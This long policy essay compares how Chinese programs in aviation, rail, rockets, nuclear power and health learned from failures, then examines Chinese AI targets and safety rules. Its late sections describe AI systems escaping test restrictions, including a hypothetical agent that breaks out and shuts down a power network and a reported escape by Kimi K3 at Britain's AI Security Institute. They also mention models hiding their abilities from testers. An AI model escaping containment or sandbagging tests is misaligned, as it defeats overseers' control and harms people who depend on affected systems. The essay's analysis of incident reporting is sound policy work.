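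Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, so South Korea investigated the 2002 Air China crash and published its criticism of the crew. China investigated that year's China Northern crash and blamed a passenger who had set a fire after buying several life insurance policies. Chinese officials were therefore willing to announce that someone had brought down an airliner on purpose, at least when that person did not work for the airline.

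### Twenty-three seconds

Flight 5735 left Kunming for Guangzhou on March 21, 2022, with 123 passengers and nine crew members, including three pilots. At 2:22 p.m. it dropped from 29,100 feet. Controllers and nearby crews called repeatedly but got no reply. The plane leveled off briefly, climbed from about 7,400 feet to 9,200, then fell again. It hit the ground so hard that pieces were buried as deep as 60 feet, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

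In a summary of preliminary findings published on April 20, the CAAC reported that the aircraft was airworthy, the crew were qualified, the weather was fine and there were no dangerous goods on board. Both recorders were badly damaged. China Eastern had grounded its Boeing 737-800s after the crash, but most were flying again that month, which suggests investigators already doubted the aircraft was to blame. On May 17 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane deliberately.

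American investigators had the data because the aircraft and its engines came from American companies. The San Mateo Daily Journal adds that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, is known as the best at reading damaged recorders. In January 2026 a Chinese citizen requested the NTSB's file under the American freedom of information law. The agency released its report on the recorders on April 29.

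While the plane was cruising, both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" at the same time. The autopilot disconnected, and about three seconds later someone pushed one of the control columns forward. The plane dived and rolled through at least one full circle. The control wheels also moved back and forth, which may mean two people were fighting over them. Nobody moved the switches back, according to *China Eastern MU5735* (2026), on the aviation blog Fliegerfaust. The flight data recorder lost power about 23 seconds after the engines did, at about 26,000 feet, so it did not record the brief climb or most of the fall.

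Neil Campbell, a former Australian investigator, told Bloomberg that the switches almost never move in flight and that this looked like a "deliberate event", according to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash*. Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* reports that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. But analysts could not recover one memory chip and could validate only about 150 of roughly 1,000 measurements, according to View from the Wing's *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash* (2026). The data also do not show which pilot did what.

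The best remaining evidence is the cockpit voice recorder, which had its own power supply and kept running. The NTSB recovered four segments of audio, gave them to the CAAC and kept no copies.

### What Annex 13 asks for

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which China has joined, sets the rules for investigating accidents. Under it, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The country leading the investigation should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. If it can't, it should issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident.

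| Due | What the CAAC released |
|---|---|
| April 2022, preliminary report | A summary, on the thirtieth day |
| March 2023, final report or statement | A short statement calling the accident "very complicated and very rare" |
| March 2024, final report or statement | A few paragraphs finding nothing wrong with the aircraft before takeoff, the crew's licenses or the weather |
| March 2025, final report or statement | Nothing |
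| March 2026, final report or statement | Nothing |

AsiaOne's *4 years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026) reported that the CAAC did not answer requests for comment on the missing updates. A document dated May 19, 2025, that circulated on Chinese social media may explain why they are missing. In it, the CAAC appears to tell a member of the public that releasing an update could endanger national security and social stability. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle could not confirm that the document was genuine. No final report is known to have appeared since. Chinese platforms deleted many posts about the American data.

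Annex 13 lets the CAAC withhold some evidence, including cockpit recordings and witness statements, partly so that crews will speak freely to investigators. But China can issue an anniversary statement without quoting a recording, as it has before. Annex 13 also calls for an investigator independent of the aviation regulator, whereas the CAAC both regulates the airline and leads the inquiry. ICAO cannot fine a country that departs from these rules, and countries may formally declare that their practice differs.

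Other countries also miss deadlines. IATA complained in March 2026 that many accident reports are late, incomplete or secret. India's final report on the June 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, was still unfinished as the first anniversary approached, according to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026). But India published a preliminary report within a month, disclosing that both fuel switches had moved to cutoff. The report also paraphrased one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denying that he had, according to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026). The finding was at least as awkward for Air India as China's was for China Eastern, and it left open who was to blame.

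### Sharing in private

Confidential reporting is compatible with official secrecy. Pilots report bad landings because the public will not hear about them, much as nuclear operators accept peer reviews because the results stay private. The CAAC can therefore run a good reporting system for professionals without becoming more open with passengers. The near misses in that system are also anonymous and mostly routine, whereas the crash of Flight 5735 involved a known crew, a state-owned airline and the families of 132 dead, and Xi Jinping had publicly called for the cause to be found quickly.

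If a pilot did crash the plane, an honest report would raise questions about how the airline chose, supervised and treated its pilots, and the regulator would have to discuss its own oversight. *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* (Thomas, 2022) reported that in May 2022 the CAAC asked frontline staff to "dare to be a safety 'whistle blower'" and tell their airlines about hazards. A month earlier, the CAAC had complained that speculation about the crash had "gravely misled the public". These positions are consistent if the CAAC wants information to reach managers and regulators but not the public.

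Secrecy has probably done limited harm to safety so far. Boeing and the FAA took part in the investigation, so they could have warned other airlines if the evidence had pointed to a faulty switch. The CAAC may also have given Chinese airlines private instructions about pilots' health and cockpit procedures, but outsiders can't check whether it did, and airlines elsewhere can't learn from any such instructions.

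The investigation of an earlier crash suggests what others could learn from a full report on flight 5735. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing 150 people. A French prosecutor announced this two days later, and investigators published a final report within a year. It described how the copilot had hidden his mental illness and recommended support groups for pilots and clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. Europe later required airlines to give pilots access to such support. If the pilots of flight 5735 showed any warning signs, China has not made them public.

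Chinese researchers may also be short of data. *Risk factors of voluntary incident reporting by aircraft maintenance personnel*, published in a Chinese safety journal, analyzes 2,687 reports from the American confidential reporting system. *Key risk identification of flight accidents based on multi-source text mining* (Tian and Luo, 2025) draws partly on Weibo posts and news reports. Neither paper shows that Chinese incident reports were unavailable, but the American reports are public and easy to search.

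Officials have been just as reticent about smaller accidents. On June 26, 2026, a flight school's light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest building, killing the pilot and injuring at least 13 people. *What does secrecy over plane crash tell us about China’s security state?* (Messina, 2026) reports that five days later, the only official account was a 60-word notice and censors had removed witnesses' videos. The tower stands a few miles from the Party's headquarters, so security worries may partly explain the silence.

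Foreign agencies might not always hold a copy of the evidence. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers since 2023. Its engines come from an American-French company, so investigators from those countries could ask to take part if one crashed, though China would not have to agree. China is developing a domestic engine to replace them. If a C919 with Chinese engines crashed in China, foreign agencies might have no file for a Chinese citizen to request.

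## What separates the programs that learned from those that did not

Chinese aviation became much safer while its regulator stayed secretive, so a program can evidently learn without being open with the public. The table compares aviation with the other eight cases. Here, a program has learned if it changed how it worked after a failure and the same kind of harm then stayed rarer for years.

| Case | Kind of deadline | Who bore the harm | How visible the failure was | Outside scrutiny | What changed |
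|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Plan quotas, race with Britain | Peasants, miners | Bad iron was easy to find; officials hid the famine | None with any power | Targets cut, markets partly restored; critics still punished |
| Nuclear tests | Race with France for the hydrogen bomb; none known for later tests | Soldiers, people downwind | Fallout is invisible and illness comes late | Foreign measurements, mostly decades later | Testing moved underground; payments to some veterans |
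| Long March 3B | None on record; commercial pressure | Engineers, villagers near the pad | Live on television | Foreign customers and insurers | Zeroing enforced, wider evacuation |
| Falling rocket stages | Space station schedule, yearly launch goals | Villagers, people under the orbit | Seen locally, then censored; radar tracked the large cores | None for villagers; foreign agencies for the cores | Slow shift to new rockets and coastal sites |
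| Industrial accidents | Yearly death ceilings | Workers, road users, neighbors | Large accidents were hard to hide, small ones easy | Some press, researchers and labor groups | Far fewer deaths in coal mines; distorted counts |
| SARS and COVID-19 | Annual political meetings | Patients, health workers, other countries | Unclear at first, then undeniable | Foreign cases, WHO, Hong Kong scientists | Reporting network built, then bypassed |
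| High-speed rail | Anniversaries, network targets | Passengers, crew | Photographs online within hours | Chinese press and internet users | Slower trains, ministry abolished |
| Nuclear power | Capacity targets | No known public harm | The disaster was in Japan | Foreign operators, IAEA | Approvals paused, newer designs, larger regulator |
| Civil aviation | None on record for growth | Passengers, crew | Crashes are hard to hide | Foreign regulators, manufacturers, IATA | Airlines separated from regulator, growth limited |

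The rocket builders, the railway and the airlines clearly learned. Coal mining did too, although false reports make it hard to say how much. Nuclear power changed after another country's failure, and its record is too short to show how much safer it became. The health system reformed after SARS but later concealed an outbreak again. Change was slowest where the people harmed were those living under falling rocket stages or downwind of the bomb tests.

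The kind of deadline a program faced explains little of the difference. The railway opened several lines just before politically important dates and still reformed within two years of its crash. The dangerous airlines of the early 1990s had no political deadline on record.

The programs that learned were mostly those that needed something the people harmed could withhold. Insurers could refuse to cover launches and rail passengers could stay home, but farmers living where rocket debris fell had nothing to withhold. Coal miners are the main exception. They had little power, but their work still became much safer, perhaps because their deaths began to hurt officials' chances of promotion.

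### Drexel and Kelley's warning

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who were researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, when they published *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), take a much darker view of this history. They argue that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China, because of its lax approach to technological hazards and its chronic mismanagement of crises.

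Drexel and Kelley's explanation of the lax approach starts with censorship. When a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, Americans saw the smoke on the news and state legislators began working on new rules. In China, they argue, the state suppresses such news, so the public can't demand change and nothing forces the government to learn. They think this "disaster amnesia" also explains why, in a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told the newsletter editor Joe Webster that optimism alone was not the problem, and that she was worried about what lay behind it, including a loose safety culture and a reckless drive to go where Americans would not.

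Drexel and Kelley add that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that ambitious challengers usually accept more risk than established leaders. If an accident then happened, officials afraid for their jobs would hide it while it got worse. Besides the famine, SARS and COVID-19, they cite the 1990s, when by their count at least one million Chinese people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were promoted even after this became known.

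In the CNAS report *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers called the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. They cited the Party's push to accelerate AI, its record in crises and its censorship of accidents. Another CNAS report, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), called China's "deficient safety culture" probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk, despite the government's regulations.

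The recommendations changed as well. The 2023 essay called on Washington to promote global safety standards and watch Chinese laboratories for dangerous developments. The 2025 report suggested that outcompeting China in spreading AI worldwide might do more good than limited safety agreements. It recommended that the United States extend its lead as far as possible and talk less about risk when promoting American AI abroad.

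These recommendations conflict with part of the original argument. If countries that are slightly behind take the greatest risks to catch up, as *Catalyzing Crisis* maintains, then extending the American lead could make China more reckless. CNAS answers that near-equality would be worse because it would start a race to the bottom. A very large lead might also persuade the follower to give up, but China was far behind both superpowers in 1964 and still hurried its bomb program, which is a reason not to count on that.

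*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley among writers whose talk of an AI arms race with China helps others justify abandoning established limits on risk. This is unfair to their essay, which urges American companies and the government to do more on safety. The criticism applies better to *Promethean Rivalry*.

### Public amnesia and engineers' memory

The cases support what Drexel and Kelley say about concealment. Chinese officials hid bad news in every decade from the 1950s on, and the money spent after SARS did not stop them from hiding it again in Wuhan.

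Their evidence that China fails to learn is weaker. They write that the nuclear tests led to nearly 200,000 premature deaths, a figure close to Takada's estimate, which is very probably much too high. They mention the 1996 rocket crash but not the fifteen years without an outright failure that followed. They say the reforms after Wenzhou had limited effects on public safety, but the high-speed network has since grown about sixfold without another crash known to have killed a passenger.

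The public's memory of an accident is separate from the engineers' memory of it. Censors can delete photographs of a wreck while the test report on the failed part survives, and rocket engineers, reactor operators and pilots all have internal procedures for recording faults. Censorship does far more damage when the only witnesses are outsiders, as when a rocket stage lands near a village. If residents can't publish what they saw, little record of it remains.

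Even institutions built in response to a disaster can become less effective. Xue and Zhong's *Turning Danger to Opportunities* describes how the government rebuilt its whole emergency management system because SARS had exposed the weaknesses of the old one. Yet parts of the new system failed in the snowstorms of 2008 and again in the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan.

### Ding and Li's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, an American research funder, that China had achieved "a remarkable safety record" in some high-risk fields, including civil aviation and nuclear power. If Chinese institutions were generally careless, those fields should have had some of the worst safety records.

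Ding and his co-author Li explain the puzzle with reputation collectives, in which companies help weaker members for their own protection. The public blames the whole industry for one firm's failures, so keeping weak firms out wouldn't protect the others, and they do better to bring those firms in and improve them. In a certification club, which awards a badge to firms that meet a standard, members gain by excluding weak firms because the badge is valuable when some firms don't have it.

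Suppose ten companies run reactors, and the weakest has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious accident. Such an accident would lead the government to halt the whole industry, at a cost of 10 billion yuan to each of the other nine. A team of visiting experts costs 50 million yuan and would cut the risk to 1 percent. Helping is worthwhile for another company if

fall in risk × its own loss > cost of helping

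With these invented numbers, that is 0.01 × 10 billion = 100 million yuan, twice the cost, so any one of the nine would gain even if it paid the whole bill. In a certification club whose customers trust the badge, an accident at an uncertified firm might cost the members nothing, and the left side of the formula would then be zero. An association is useful because each of the nine would rather let another company pay, and common dues solve that problem.

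WANO, the nuclear operators' association, fits this theory well. It reviews weak operators as well as strong ones and keeps their grades private, which would make no sense if membership were meant to certify safety. IATA, the airlines' association, fits less well, because airlines must pass IATA's safety audit to be members, as in a certification club. Chinese crews also got much of their foreign training from outside any association.

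Ding and Li tested the idea on three industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Because they chose industries where safety had improved, they could trace how foreign associations might have helped but not how often such associations fail. They did not interview any Chinese practitioners. A plant manager in Zhejiang, for example, could have told them whether he changed a procedure because of a WANO review, an order from Beijing or an accident at his own plant, whereas the association's documents will tend to credit the association.

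Coal mining and the railway both improved without such a collective, and the Long March rockets stayed reliable after most foreign customers had left.

### Income, technology, regulators and attention

National income only partly explains why some Chinese programs became safer than others, although many people expect countries to become rich first and then clean and safe. Poverty is therefore an incomplete answer to Suttmeier's (2008) question in *The "Sixth Modernization"?* of why China had failed to develop ways of managing the risks of rapid industrial growth. Money matters, since an airline has to be able to afford new aircraft. But every industry in China shares the same national income, and in any given year some were far safer than others. Income per person in dollars also rose nearly eightfold between 2003 and 2019, yet officials in Wuhan in 2019 behaved much like those in Guangdong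 in 2003.

Imported technology explains part of aviation's improvement. The lack of it may explain part of the Wenzhou crash, because the signaling unit that failed was a Chinese design. But China's rockets became reliable with mostly domestic technology.

The power of regulators is a more likely explanation. The nuclear and aviation regulators, which had some distance from the companies and local officials they watched, did better than the disease control centers, which had none. The rocket industry is an exception, since it improved even though its own people decide whether a fault has been resolved. Rocket engineers may need an outside regulator less because another launch soon tests their work. Nobody can test a reactor's defenses against a large tsunami that way, so independent review matters more for reactors.

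How easily officials could fake the number that leaders asked for mattered more than leaders' attention, which did not separate success from failure. Mao followed steel output closely, and Zhou Enlai followed the bomb tests down to the weather. The deaths counted against the death ceilings were harder to fake than steel output but easier to fake than airliner crashes, because officials controlled the counting but could not easily hide a big explosion.

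Public anger helped the victims' families in Wenzhou, but that kind of pressure seems to be getting rarer. According to Echowall's *Those who have disappeared again*, local authorities now quickly send police to seal off a disaster site, admit only approved media and put victims' families in hotels away from journalists. After part of the Meizhou–Dabu expressway in Guangdong collapsed in 2024, a magazine identified some of the dead, but its article soon disappeared. If public anger was necessary for the railway reforms, the next crash may lead to weaker reforms.

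### Challenger and Chernobyl

Two disasters outside China in 1986 help separate the effects of Chinese institutions from the effects of deadlines. On January 28, the American space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. On April 26, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine.

NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. After one bad case in 1985, managers placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers objected that the data did not prove the danger, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

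In her 1996 study of the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed what she called the normalization of deviance, rather than managers knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers accepted a little more damage as normal. *Disaster Incubation* describes this as groups gradually developing work cultures that accept or overlook certain risks. On this view, a deadline does most of its harm well before the eve of launch, by influencing which worries people stop raising.

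Nobody in Beijing was involved, and American reporters could write freely. China's zeroing rules would, in principle, have kept the fault open until engineers explained it, but NASA also had a rule, and its managers waived it. Outsiders can't tell how often Chinese managers waive theirs.

Production targets and secrecy were both present at Chernobyl. According to histories of the accident, managers signed off the reactor as complete at the end of 1983, in time for the annual plan, although one safety test had not yet succeeded. Operators were trying to carry out that test on the night of the explosion. Soviet media announced the accident two days later, after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation.

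The political systems differed most in how they responded to failure. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission heard public testimony from the booster engineers and reported within about four months. The shuttle was grounded for 32 months, slightly longer than the Long March 5 after its 2017 failure. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of Chernobyl's type fairly quickly, while their government was still blaming the operators. Chinese programs have similarly tended to fix problems privately with little public explanation.

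Openness did not keep NASA safe for good. In 2003 another shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return after managers had come to treat foam strikes at launch as routine. Investigators found that NASA had been under pressure to finish a section of the space station by February 19, 2004, and had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date.

In a presentation for Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, Knief (2016) listed eleven causes shared by the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, the Bhopal gas leak in India and the American reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Disasters in three very different countries had these causes in common, so a bad safety culture is not peculiar to China. But organizations that never had a disaster may have many of the same weaknesses, so a list drawn only from disasters can't show which ones were decisive.

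Schedule pressure can erode safety under any political system, and Chinese programs have also failed without such pressure. China's institutions matter more after a failure, because officials can keep the news from people who might act on it, and the people harmed have few ways to object.

### The conditions the evidence supports

The best-supported condition for learning is that someone outside the program's chain of command could see the failure and withhold something the program needed. Insurers filled this role in 1996, rail passengers and the State Council did in 2011, and foreign partners and Beijing together did in aviation. Seeing the failure was not enough without that power, as with the doctors in Wuhan, who saw the outbreak before almost anyone else but could only warn their friends.

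The evidence is somewhat weaker for a second condition, that leaders could correct the fault without giving up the goal. The railway could slow its trains and keep building, and the nuclear industry could switch to newer designs. In 1959, correcting steel and grain policy meant admitting that Mao had been wrong, and the leaders punished the man who said so.

Learning was also easier where failures were frequent or repeatable enough for engineers to check their repairs, as with rockets and airliners. Epidemics and reactor disasters gave far fewer chances to practice, so learning in such fields may be slower whatever the government does.

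This comparison cannot show how likely the next Chinese program is to be safe. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them, so several explanations will always fit. The cases are also not independent, since the railway and the nuclear industry both slowed down in the same few months of 2011 under the same cabinet.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because writers choose cases in which something dramatic happened. If China had run 100 large technical programs, 10 of which had a disaster, and a writer picked five of those 10 and four of the other 90, programs with disasters would make up 56 percent of the sample but only 10 percent of all the programs. The nine cases here leave out the Three Gorges Dam and the BeiDou navigation satellites, among many others, and including them could make the count better or worse.

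## Targets and safety rules in Chinese AI policy

No public document shows that the Chinese government has ordered anyone to build AGI by a certain date. The history of China's state programs would apply most directly to AI if there were such an order. Chinese leaders have set many dated targets for AI, but nearly all concern how widely people use it, and private companies build most of the country's leading models.

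### The argument that China is pursuing AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. Johnson starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which covered research on "general" AI models. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that Chinese leaders consider AGI attainable and believe that frontier research and wide use of AI support each other.

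The argument is weakest where it moves from AI to AGI. Xi was talking about AI in general, and Johnson himself calls the remarks a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. The AI Plus milestones are adoption targets, which a country could meet with models far short of AGI.

The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous. It can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or something closer to "general-purpose AI" (AI Safety in China, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). Johnson writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, but the phrase he quotes from the 2017 plan contains it. If planners have used these words since 2017, finding them in a later document is weak evidence of a new goal.

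Local governments have come closest to writing AGI plans with dates. Beijing published measures on general AI in 2023 as part of a plan that ran to 2025, and Anhui province had a three-year plan for the same period. The two governments offered computing power, shared training data and prize competitions, one of which drew more than 300 teams. Johnson mentions no date for achieving AGI in either plan.

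### The argument that it is not

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of a US–China race to AGI powerful but misleading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies competing instead to make models cheaper, get them adopted worldwide and build them into cars, phones and robots. Some executives do talk about AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

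The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 mostly supports this view. It includes a call to "explore development paths" for general AI but sets no date. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), a post on an internet forum, complains that the call takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "explore" as a hedge by leaders who are not convinced that ever-larger models are the only route.

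According to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, guidelines that the Party and the cabinet issued in October 2026 commit the government to achieving breakthroughs in AI theory, using the whole-nation system to speed up "landmark products", and carrying out AI Plus in full. But they also warn officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new industries.

The evidence therefore favors the skeptics, but the policy could change. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to American limits on chip exports and to Chinese companies' smaller budgets. If leaders stress wide use of AI because they are short of chips, they might change their minds once they have enough. A secret AGI program is also possible, since China secretly started its nuclear weapons program in 1955. An AGI program would be harder to hide, because the researchers and the largest computing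 clusters are mostly in companies that foreigners watch closely.

Xi's words to the Politburo do describe a race, however, and American companies have been releasing stronger models every few months.

### What the dated targets cover

| Policy | Target | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | By 2030, make China the world's main center of AI innovation, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | Science ministry, with other ministries |
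| AI Plus, August 2025 | Adoption of smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030; an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035 | State planning agency coordinates; ministries and local governments carry it out |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | AI-related industries worth over 10 trillion yuan by 2030, in the planning minister's projection | State planning agency |
| AI in the software industry, September 2026 | By 2028, AI coding tools in use at more than 20,000 major software companies | Industry ministry |

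闫 (2026), in *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, reported the last of these.

The adoption targets resemble the plan quotas of the earlier cases. The State Council did not specify how to measure the 70 percent, so local officials have some freedom in what they count. No published rule is known to make a mayor's promotion depend on it. But the October guidelines warned of swarms, probably because local officials were already rushing to please Beijing. The guidelines also threaten to hold officials accountable for major losses from "blind investment", but that threat covers wasted money rather than unsafe models.

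The 2017 plan also called for China to have a first set of AI laws and ethical rules by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI's risks. Regulators arguably met this goal with a series of separate rules. China still has no general AI law, though Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said in July 2026 that the government would speed up work on one.

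The 2026 five-year plan covers AI safety in much more detail than the previous one, including safety assessments, risk warnings and emergency response. But the only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, and it sets no numerical safety target to match the one in trillions of yuan. In the terms that Edin's township officials used, adoption looks like a hard target and safety like a soft one.

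A numerical safety target might not help much, since under the death ceilings officials learned to manage the count. Tests that every large model must pass before release would be harder to fake, provided someone other than the developer ran them. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark of this general kind. The stated concerns include data leaks and models that make things up.

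### Private companies and state power

The companies at the frontier include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. Jiang credited DeepSeek and Moonshot, both private startups, with publishing models of a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

The Party appointed the people who ran the bomb, railway and reactor programs and could set their deadlines, whereas investors, customers and competitors set most of the pace at an AI startup. The nearest precedents are the commercial rocket launches of the 1990s and today's private rocket companies, both of which have had accidents without political deadlines. AI has one safety advantage over the railway, at least on paper, because the agencies that regulate it do not build the leading models, while the railway ministry inspected its own trains.

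The state could still put pressure on these companies quickly. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they would cover the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Models already in the public domain would be exempt. A ministry spokesperson said one aim was to keep AI "under human control".

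The proposal was only a draft, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. Officials could demand data on model failures just as abruptly.

### Filing before release

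Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the US think tank New America, writes that the review mainly checks whether a model follows the censorship rules. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a dangerous model and run it on its own computers without filing.

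Chinese regulators take more extreme risks seriously. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A third version, in September 2026, extended the framework to open-source models and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

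The frameworks are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies went further, issuing guidelines for agents that call on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior.

Enforcement has concentrated on easier problems than loss of control. Mills reports that the CAC penalized the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labeling AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also connects the year's tougher enforcement with labeling. Binding rules do change companies' behavior. Sacks found that some companies removed their chatbots from app stores when rules on companion chatbots took effect in July, but nothing comparable has happened over loss of control.

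### Who reports a failure, and how fast

China has no reporting rule specifically for AI accidents. The closest is a set of measures on cybersecurity incidents that took effect on November 1, 2025. They cover anyone who runs a network in China, including AI companies.

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must report cybersecurity incidents to the department that oversees them and to the police within one hour, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). If the incident is major, that department has 30 minutes to tell the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Other operators have four hours to tell the provincial CAC, which has one hour to pass on a report of a major incident.

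Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in Beijing at 2 a.m. and shuts down part of a power company's network, and both companies notice at once. The power company must report by 3 a.m., and the national regulator should know by 3:30. The AI company has until 6 a.m. to tell the city's regulator, which has until 7 a.m. to tell the national one. As written, these deadlines are much shorter than the 24 hours Chinese hospitals normally had to report a disease.

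If engineers stop the agent before it reaches anyone else's network, the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. The measures define an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has a negative impact on the nation, society or the economy, according to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025). A software defect can cause an incident, but there must be harm. The company could reach the same conclusion if a test showed that a model can help make a weapon or that it hides its abilities from testers.

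In a similar case in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers made the escape public, but Moonshot probably had no duty to report it under the Chinese measures, since it took place in a British laboratory and did no known damage in China.

Lawyers disagree about how serious an incident must be for the reporting deadlines to apply. Mayer Brown interprets them as covering only incidents that are at least "relatively major", and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than a million people's personal information. According to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, the deadlines apply whatever the severity. An AI company that has had an embarrassing failure has a reason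 to prefer Mayer Brown's interpretation.

An operator that conceals an incident faces severe penalties if serious harm follows. One that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may get leniency or escape liability, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. This is a sensible policy, similar to the one Shanghai Airlines offered its pilots. But the airline could use flight recorders to detect incidents that pilots didn't report. An AI company holds its own logs, so concealment may be harder to detect.

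Routing incident reports through the provinces is a weakness that should be familiar from Wuhan. A provincial CAC office works under the provincial Party leadership, which may have spent years attracting AI companies and showing them off to Beijing. If the office decides that an incident is not major, the one-hour deadline for telling the national regulator does not apply.

### What companies may decide for themselves

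Chinese standards let companies choose whether to pay for an outside safety assessment, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also notes that Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea the American company Anthropic has promoted. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that cover matters such as testing their models for dangerous behavior.

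The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes. It launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its main role is to represent China in discussions abroad, and it can't license models, inspect laboratories or fine companies.

Lee and Hedlin (2026) write that China has no central AI safety agency with a specific mandate. The CAC, the industry ministry, the NDRC, the science ministry and others share the work. Their essay, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, is about the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Lee and Hedlin add that neither country's leading companies now supply the information such a channel would need. American federal law does not specifically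 require AI companies to report safety incidents, so China's general cybersecurity rule is, if anything, stricter.

Emergency planning is also unfinished. The five-year plan and the October guidelines both promise an emergency response system for AI. At the legislature's annual meetings in March, the former industry minister Miao Wei proposed a joint mechanism across departments, with regular drills, which suggests that none was working yet. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that draft data rules published in November would have AI companies set up emergency procedures and channels for complaints. Companies that took reasonable measures could use that fact to reduce their legal liability.

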